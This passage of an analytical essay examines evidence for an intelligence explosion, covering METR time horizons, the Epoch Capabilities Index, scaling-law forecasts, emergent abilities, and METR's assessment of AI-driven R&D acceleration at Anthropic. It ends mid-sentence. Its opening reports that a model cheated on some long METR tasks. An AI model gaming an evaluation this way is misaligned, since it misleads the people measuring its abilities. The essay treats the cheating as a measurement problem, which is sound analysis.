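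A few doubtful runs can therefore greatly change the estimated time horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some of the long tasks. Its estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if the cheating runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

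The human timings are also open to doubt. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the slowest people often never finish. However, METR thinks its times probably overstate how long a professional would need, because the testers didn't know the project before starting each task.

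Errors like these distort the horizons more than the growth rate. If every timing is double the true value, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by reanalysing METR's data. Counting the failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers changed them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The available data can't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers. That would make long tasks look too short, and true growth would be faster than the chart suggests.

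### The rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI draws on many more kinds of test than METR's tasks do. Epoch AI fits separate straight lines to the record-setting reasoning models and the record-setting models without reasoning. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the other rises by 6. The table lists some of the scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI |
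|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157.1 |

No model released between mid-June and mid-August set a record, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the two newest models in the data. By 13 August the trend line for reasoning models had reached 164.5, two points above Claude Fable 5's score, a gap well within the usual scatter. Newer models have since taken the lead. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the top scorers in November.

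A gain of 14 points on the published index is roughly 0.6 of a unit on the original scale that Ho and colleagues used, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart on the index and 1.05 units apart on that scale. If a model scores 50% today on a benchmark with a slope of 4, its successor a year later would score about 92% at the faster rate of progress, or about 74% at the slower one. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, like WinoGrande, even the faster rate would raise the score only to about 65%.

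### A test for acceleration

A line drawn through two periods will nearly always be a little steeper in one of them. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, the researchers used a more demanding test, which asks which curve best predicts models that it has not yet seen. They applied it to four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
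- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which a model has to write working machine-learning code in five attempts, without outside tools.

The researchers compared eight curves. One was a single straight line, which represents progress at a constant rate. Two allowed a break, one between reasoning models and other models, and the other wherever the data suggested. The remaining five bent smoothly upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error in predicting results over the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test.

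On the first three measures, progress had clearly accelerated. The pair of separate lines predicted best overall, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and growth two to three times as fast afterwards. However, several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. These two possibilities lead to very different forecasts, and only continuing acceleration fits the idea of an explosion.

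WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change in the trend would be easy to miss.

The three measures that show faster progress mostly cover mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning well and which developers have worked on deliberately. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

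The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain, because longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and larger inference budgets all arrived within a few months of one another. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and the change in METR's horizons to October 2024. Both dates could plausibly be off by several months, because each series has so few record-setting models. The pace may have changed again since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

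### Other kinds of work

METR has also estimated time horizons outside its own set of software tasks. It found that the horizons differed greatly between domains but grew exponentially at similar rates. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

If the growth rates really are the same, a difference in level amounts to a delay. A domain where horizons are 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach today's leading level in a little over two years if horizons double every four months, or in nearly four years if they double every seven. A model's weakness at some kind of work would then be little evidence of how long the weakness will last.

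If the third premise is true, growth rates should be similar across domains, since a broad improvement should raise every horizon at once. But similar rates don't prove the premise, because developers could produce the same pattern by spending money on each domain separately. The comparison also needs tests with known human times and clear scoring, which leaves out much of ordinary work.

In some domains, the time a task takes humans is also a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. METR itself found only a weak relationship between the two for questions about videos. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites this result and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which also found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the relationship is weak, β is small and the curve is nearly flat, so a tiny improvement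 can lengthen the horizon a great deal. Suppose two agents' horizons both grow from 32 minutes to 256. The chance of success on a 32-minute task rises from 50% to 86% for an agent with β = 0.6, but only to 57% for one with β = 0.1, even though the agents appear to have improved equally when only their horizons are compared.

The latest evidence on messier work gives less support to the idea of a simple delay. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly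 than the extrapolation between June and October, so the gap was widening. Four months is a short period, and the larger figures are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, but if the pattern lasts, progress on benchmarks will overstate both the level and the growth of AI's ability to do such work.

METR's November update also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new evaluations of AI produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models with a time horizon of a working week in software therefore still failed at other parts of an AI researcher's job. These results come from a single date, so they do not show how fast such abilities are improving.

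### Exponential in hours, straight in logarithms

If a time horizon doubles at regular intervals, it grows exponentially in hours but its logarithm rises at a constant rate, so whether the growth looks explosive depends on the scale. The ECI behaves much like the logarithm. A recent year of progress added about 14 points to the index and multiplied the time horizon by about ten.

Even the finding of acceleration depends on this choice of scale. Epoch AI tested the logarithm of the horizon, so a steady doubling counted as constant progress and only a shrinking doubling time counted as acceleration. If it had tested the number of hours, a steady doubling would also have counted as acceleration.

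*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure solves this problem. One degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has a unit of AI capability that always stands for the same improvement. The paper concludes that nobody can say whether capability is growing exponentially or stalling, or even whether a particular model was a big leap. This goes a little too far, because one can answer such questions on a particular scale, such as hours. But it is right about claims of exponential growth in intelligence that don't name a scale.

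Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was for 26 AI models and compared this with how long the tasks took people. Difficulty rose steadily with the time people needed over most of the range, but tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard, so a model that could do the shortest of these could do most of the others. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

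This could have exaggerated the speed-up. In 2024 a leading model such as GPT-4o still had a horizon of about six minutes, so the trend since 2024 includes the easy stretch, which models passed through quickly. But even after that stretch, the horizon doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (one hour) and Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours), much faster than the original rate of once every seven months.

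Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on the test's own scale, without converting it into human time. After stretching that scale to match METR's, they reproduced METR's published trend almost exactly, and more closely than they had with their corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at these tasks than of how many human hours models can replace.

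The gap between developers can be measured in time instead of points on a capability scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scores 157.3 on the ECI. That is above the record OpenAI set in February and below the one it set in March, so Moonshot was about four to five months behind. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change this estimate, because the models' order and release dates would stay the same. Such delays are the best evidence on whether one developer is outpacing the others, but they can't show how fast the whole field is moving.

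### Hours, costs and revenue

Scales that have a meaning outside the test let people decide which kind of growth they care about. Hours of human work are the most natural such scale, because a manager knows what a two-day job is. A growing time horizon means that models can take on larger pieces of work without help, but it doesn't measure the work's value. If the horizon is set at a 50% success rate, the model also fails about half the tasks of that length. Nobody can time people on a task that no person has ever completed, such as proving that VP ≠ VNP. Year-long projects are hard to place on the scale too, because they usually need several people, whose hours can't simply be added together.

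Time horizons don't measure whether a model is worth using, which depends on its cost. Horizons can grow simply because testers spend more on each task, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, discusses whether rising costs explain the trend.

A model with a longer time horizon does not always save more money. Suppose a programmer charges $100 an hour, so a 12-hour job costs $1,200. If an AI attempt costs $60, takes the programmer an hour to check and succeeds half the time, each finished job costs ($60 + $100) / 0.5 = $320. Now suppose a new model doubles the horizon to 24 hours, but each attempt costs $1,000 and takes two hours to check. At the same success rate, each finished job costs ($1,000 + $200) / 0.5 = $2,400, which is what the programmer would charge, so the model saves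 nothing. Conversely, when chips get cheaper, the cost of a job falls even though the model is no better at it.

Revenue covers every kind of work that customers will pay for, including work that no benchmark can score. According to Li and Bye, the leading developers' revenues have been growing about fivefold a year, which is fast for any industry. But revenue is better evidence of how much people value AI than of how capable AI is, because it can grow for years while customers find new uses for an unchanged model, and competition can hold it down while models improve.

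An employer may care only whether the work is good enough to accept. Hong's test at Epoch AI applied that standard to tasks from the organisation's own work. None of the six models met it, including the two that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Under a pass-or-fail standard, years of steady improvement can look like no progress until a model passes, and then like a sudden leap.

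## What can be predicted from growth in compute

Altman's phrase "continuous and predictable" suggests that people could calculate a rapid leap in general intelligence in advance from the size of the next training run, so it would not surprise them. But someone who knows how much compute a model will get might want to predict its loss, its score on a known benchmark, whether it will have a particular ability, or how capable AI in general will be on a given date. Forecasts of general capability are much less reliable than forecasts of loss. Loss depends on little besides compute, data and competent training, while general capability on a given date also depends on budgets, inventions and what developers choose to train for.

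### Loss

The scaling law for loss is the most dependable of the formulas, but even it has a limited range. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to language models with 4 million to 34 million weights and used it to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. The predictions were accurate only after a thorough search for the best training settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Trying 4 combinations of settings for each model size revealed no law, trying 64 revealed a rough one, and trying 256 produced one that predicted well.

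When the researchers fitted curves to separate samples of runs, the curves gave similar predictions for models close in size to those in the samples but different predictions for much larger ones, because each curve implied a different irreducible loss. Estimates of this loss can change which design looks better. One version of the transformer did better than another over the range of sizes tested, but when the researchers estimated the irreducible loss separately for each version, the other seemed to overtake it at sizes beyond that range.

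Among models trained on the same data, those with equal loss tend to have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. This no longer holds when the data changes, and developers often change their data between models. A correct forecast of a new model's loss can therefore leave its abilities uncertain.

### Scores on a known benchmark

The usual way to predict a benchmark score is to predict the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the middle step and fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

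−ln Q = A / C^α

- Q is the accuracy, between 0 and 1. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers rescaled it so that guessing scores 0.
- C is the training compute.
- A and α are fitted constants, which differ from one benchmark to another.

If α is 0.3, for example, ten times the compute halves −ln Q. A model that scores 6% would then reach 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% after successive tenfold increases. Under this formula, scores can therefore rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off.

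Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion weights, fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times as large. The table shows the average errors for five of their 12 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Error in percentage points | Error as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.55% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 2.6 | 3.5% |
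| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 2.0 | 4.7% |

The prediction error on the programming problems is large in relative terms only because the models solved few of them. In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 2.0% on average, while two versions of the usual method were off by 6.4% and 6.7%. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding, in which an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score and can grow.

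These forecasts are good over a small increase in compute. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs grow 6.7-fold in about 14 months. The biggest run in the study also used less than a twenty-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra. According to Krajewski, OpenAI had extrapolated further before it released GPT-4, predicting results on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

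The formula also works only under favourable conditions. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe without post-training, and each fit covered a single data mixture. When they switched to ordinary web text, their models stayed at chance level in programming and mathematics regardless of compute. The fits also excluded runs that scored within five percentage points of chance. The formula therefore describes how a score rises once a model has begun to improve at a task, but it doesn't predict when improvement will begin.

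Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to account for post-training, which can greatly raise scores without any change in pre-training compute. They collected results for thousands of models and, for each of six benchmarks, drew an S-shaped curve that 98% of models at any level of compute should score on or below. The curves estimate the best scores a developer can realistically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. For 10^24 FLOP, they give 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge) and 54% on MATH level 5.

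Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves held over time by fitting them to models from one period, usually three months, and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models within the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. However, a flat line that ignored compute also came fairly close, missing the intended share by an average of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve. The checks also covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so they show that the relationship held for a few months, but not that it extends to larger amounts of compute.

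In mathematics, the best score for a given model size kept rising. For a model with 13 billion weights, the estimated best score on MATH level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast based on model size alone would have missed these gains entirely. Much of the improvement probably came from better training methods, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which a formula based on compute cannot predict.

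*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend at all. Small differences in method also affected the results. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and then fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean scaling law in another's. One difference was that the first group offered fewer answer choices.

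The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers had different standards of success. Krajewski's group chose 12 popular benchmarks and left out scores close to guessing. Lourie, Hu and Cho kept all 46 tasks and looked for a nearly straight line between the score and a simple function of the loss, so they could count an S-shaped rise as a failure, whereas Krajewski's formula predicts one. A developer can reasonably predict a somewhat larger model's scores if it is the same kind of model, but first has to check which benchmarks have scores that follow a regular trend.

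### The arrival of a particular ability

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. According to *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), they added that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have directly predicted the ability. Emergent abilities listed in *Agentic Large Language Models* include reasoning in several steps and translating after seeing a few examples. Models performed no better than chance up to a certain size, and much better beyond it. If this pattern was common, nobody could safely predict what the next model would be unable to do.

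The following year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a task requires getting all 20 steps right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p^20.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 85% | 17 | 3.9% |
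| 90% | 18 | 12.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 35.8% |

Progress is perfectly steady when measured by correct steps, but the share of tasks finished rises from almost none for the first model to more than a third for the last. The first model would more likely than not score zero on a test with 50 such tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that mixing easy and hard questions in one test can also create a false threshold.

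On Schaeffer's argument, abilities are easier to predict, but only for someone who knows which steps to measure. Even then, small errors in estimating each step's accuracy compound. A forecaster who expects 95% accuracy per step, plus or minus two percentage points, must allow for 23% to 54% accuracy on a 20-step task. And nobody has a list of the steps for an ability such as inventing a new kind of proof.

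Researchers later found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Sharp changes have also appeared in continuous measures and inside networks during training.

Luck partly explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random starting points, and tested them on longer numbers than they had practised on. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that could not. The share of successful models rose fairly gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump if an unsuccessful model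 happened to be followed by a successful one. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so strict marking does not fully explain them. There was also a real threshold, because no model succeeded below a certain size, which was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

They found something similar in a language model with 500 million weights. They randomly reset its final layers 80 times and trained each copy further. One group of copies scored near zero on MMLU, and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The first group had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. All copies of a model three times as large learned the format.

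Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training. They used ten small models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, though the exact moment was random. That moment coincided with a change in the network's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects which earlier tokens to use. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the change, that version gained the ability.

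Abilities may therefore follow a smooth law, but it would predict only the probability that a training run produces a given skill. For example, 30% of runs at one model size might produce the skill, and 80% at ten times that size. Knowing these odds would be useful, but a developer who can afford only one large run still couldn't be sure of getting the skill. These experiments used tiny models, and nobody can afford the hundreds of runs needed to find out whether luck matters as much in the largest models.

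### General capability on a given date

Forecasting general capability requires predicting the inputs as well as their effects. If compute grows between 2.5-fold and fivefold a year, and efficiency between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold, effective compute will grow between 91-fold and about 18,600-fold in three years. Forecasters usually avoid this problem by extrapolating capability directly from its past trend.

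In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon of any model at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 by year-end. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the longest horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

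Twelve hours was half the median, but one more doubling would reach it, and ten months remained. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours, or a working week. That passed the median and reached the top of Cotra's original range, but was well short of 100 hours. So far, the result lies between Cotra's original forecast, which gave a lot of weight to the slower trend since 2019, and the revision, which assumed that the recent pace would continue.

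Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, broke a seemingly steady trend in AI capabilities. Anthropic tracks capabilities with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. With Mythos Preview included, the index had recently been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the faster period. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview accurately, and a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have changed its score. Anthropic did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

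In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the jump amounted to about six months of progress in two months. Todd considers four explanations for the jump, which lead to different expectations about later models.

| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Chance, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals | Later models return to the old trend |
| An unusually large increase in training compute | Progress slows again, because Anthropic can't keep making such large increases |
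| The model learned general skills for long tasks | Scores on long computer tasks keep accelerating |
| AI made Anthropic's researchers much more productive | Progress stays faster on most measures |

Todd finds the first two most plausible. The second is supported by Mythos Preview's price, which was about five times its predecessor's and suggests a model about five times as large. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, five times the compute would add roughly 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 to a model's capability, or about six points on Epoch AI's published index. That is about five months of progress at the recent rate, so unusually large training compute could explain the whole four-month lead. But the formula's constant is very uncertain, and Anthropic has not published the model's training compute. Anthropic credits advances by human researchers, which it has not described publicly.

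Other measures suggest that the jump was concentrated in a few skills. Outside estimates that Todd cites put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's public index. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released in June, was also on trend, and Epoch AI puts it less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro from April. In cybersecurity, however, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, based on about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks later and did about as well on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, according to *How good is Mythos?* If a rival reached the same level so soon, luck at Anthropic can't fully explain the jump.

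In late May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. This is only slight evidence against a lasting acceleration, because just seven weeks had passed since Mythos Preview and the Opus models are probably smaller than it.

Forecasts for more distant milestones are harder to judge, partly because so much depends on the wording. For example, the milestone of AI outperforming most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation is very demanding because of the word "every". If AI had a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each of 200 occupations by some date, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 13% chance of meeting it in all of them. The true figure would be higher because the occupations have a lot in common. Still, a forecaster could expect AI to transform most office work within ten years and the last occupation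 to take another ten or twenty. Such a forecast could remain untested for decades, unlike Cotra's, which was open to correction within weeks.

### Trends and theories

A trend can continue for years without anyone knowing why, and then change without warning. The Epoch Capabilities Index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models arrived, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Nothing in the earlier scores indicated when this would happen. Zhang and colleagues' curves have the same weakness, because a new kind of training would show up only after models had started to score above them.

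A theory of a trend would explain what sustains it, and therefore what would end it. The limits on money and electricity provide something like this for compute, whose growth should slow once budgets stop rising. But compute is only an input to capability, which could keep rising quickly if better methods compensated for the slower growth in compute.

Cotra theorizes that AI time horizons, measured by how long a task would take one person, should grow faster and faster, starting at about the time Cotra was writing. A project that would take one person a year can usually be split into smaller pieces, unlike an hour of debugging. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a long project while others worked on the pieces, and the project's length would hardly matter. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month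 task. A reader of Todd's article objected that junior programmers who can handle several weeks of work can't necessarily lead a project that lasts for years.

This theory can be tested because it predicts when the trend should bend upward. The horizon grew from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September. It doubled about every four months, no faster than the trend since 2023. The predicted bend had not appeared by September, although both estimates are rough and METR has had few tasks long enough to reveal it.

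Baherwani and colleagues come closer to a theory for particular abilities, but only on artificial tasks. In one, a model had to work out which few digits of a sequence determined each digit of the next sequence. Some versions became impossible to learn as the sequences got longer, but the network learned one hard version almost at once when the correct attention pattern was built into it. Researchers can begin to predict what a model will fail to learn on such tasks, and why, but nobody can yet do this for the abilities that matter most in leading models.

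Without such a theory, it is hard to predict developments or to rule them out. In the same post, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She still thought this unlikely, but for the first time she could find no solid trend to extrapolate to show that it wouldn't happen soon.

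## Whether better AI speeds up further improvement

The fourth premise allows for feedback, in which AI helps produce the better methods and extra computing power that make the next AI more capable. Some feedback clearly exists, since AI developers use their own models to write code and run experiments. People disagree about how strong the feedback is and whether one company could keep the benefits to itself.

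### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom's relation, from *Superintelligence*, is the simplest way to set out the problem:

dI/dt = O / R.

- I is the system's intelligence, so dI/dt is the rate at which it improves.
- O is the effort that people and machines put into improving it, weighted by how skilful the effort is. Bostrom calls this optimization power.
- R is the system's resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance.

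If effort and resistance stay the same, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Feedback matters once the AI supplies most of the effort. If effort is then proportional to intelligence and resistance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance instead doubles whenever intelligence doubles, it cancels out the added effort, and intelligence again rises by the same amount each year. If resistance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential.

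The relation is closer to a definition than a theory, because resistance only means the effort needed for each unit of improvement. It can't be used to predict anything until someone finds out how resistance changes as AI gets better. Yudkowsky asked much the same question in terms of investment, namely how much further improvement an AI gets back if it reinvests its intelligence in improving itself.

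He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many further fissions each fission causes. If each improvement in an AI leads to another 0.9 times as large, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which never exceeds 10. If each is instead 1.1 times as large as the last, the total grows without limit. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

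### One company or the whole field

Hanson objects to the idea of a local explosion, in which one project leaves everyone else behind. If a much more capable system takes thousands of separate improvements, as he argues, no single project is likely to make them all. A better AI speeds up research at the company that built it, but it also helps customers, suppliers and rivals, who can use it or copy the ideas behind it.

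Suppose a company is one year ahead of its nearest rival when its new AI triples the pace of research. If it keeps the AI to itself for a year, it makes three years' worth of ordinary progress while the rival makes one, and its lead grows from one year's worth to three. If it sells the AI immediately, both companies make three years' worth and the lead stays at one year's worth, which the rival could cover in four months at the new pace.

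Real companies do something in between. They sell most of their models, but their own staff often get them first, and some models never go on sale. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public still has the previous generation. Longer delays weaken Hanson's point about sharing. So far, though, rivals have stayed close. For example, OpenAI roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview on cyber tests within about two weeks.

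Even if Hanson is right, better AI could still speed up progress across the whole field by helping every developer equally, so that none pulls ahead.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether better AI speeds up further improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. METR accepts donations but no payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

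According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. The scores included those of unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try these models and was not given the chance.

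METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Central estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across different choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
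| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The central estimate means that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

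METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, an 80% share means it would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

All these figures apply to well-specified tasks with clear criteria for success. METR is uncertain how such scores relate to wider usefulness and notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. However, researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

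Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. If that is accurate, Anthropic has discoveries that rivals could use, as Hanson would expect, and is trying to keep them from spreading.

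Two other facts affect how much readers can rely on the assessment. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, and METR had not reached a conclusion by then.

The public evidence can be read in more than one way. The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it fits quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic built its Mythos models, combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which is still an acceleration but a milder one. Mowshowitz reports that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who looked only at public models could argue for one jump and no change in the underlying rate.

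METR's findings differed from what its staff had expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic credited AI with a significant but less than twofold speed-up. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

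### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so the two growth rates add up:

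pace of progress = growth rate of compute + growth rate of efficiency.

Suppose compute and software efficiency each contributed one unit to the old pace of progress, for a total of two. Doubling the pace brings the total to four. If compute still contributes one unit, efficiency must contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast as before. If efficiency used to triple every year, it would now have to grow 27-fold (3³) a year.

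Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A common way to represent this is

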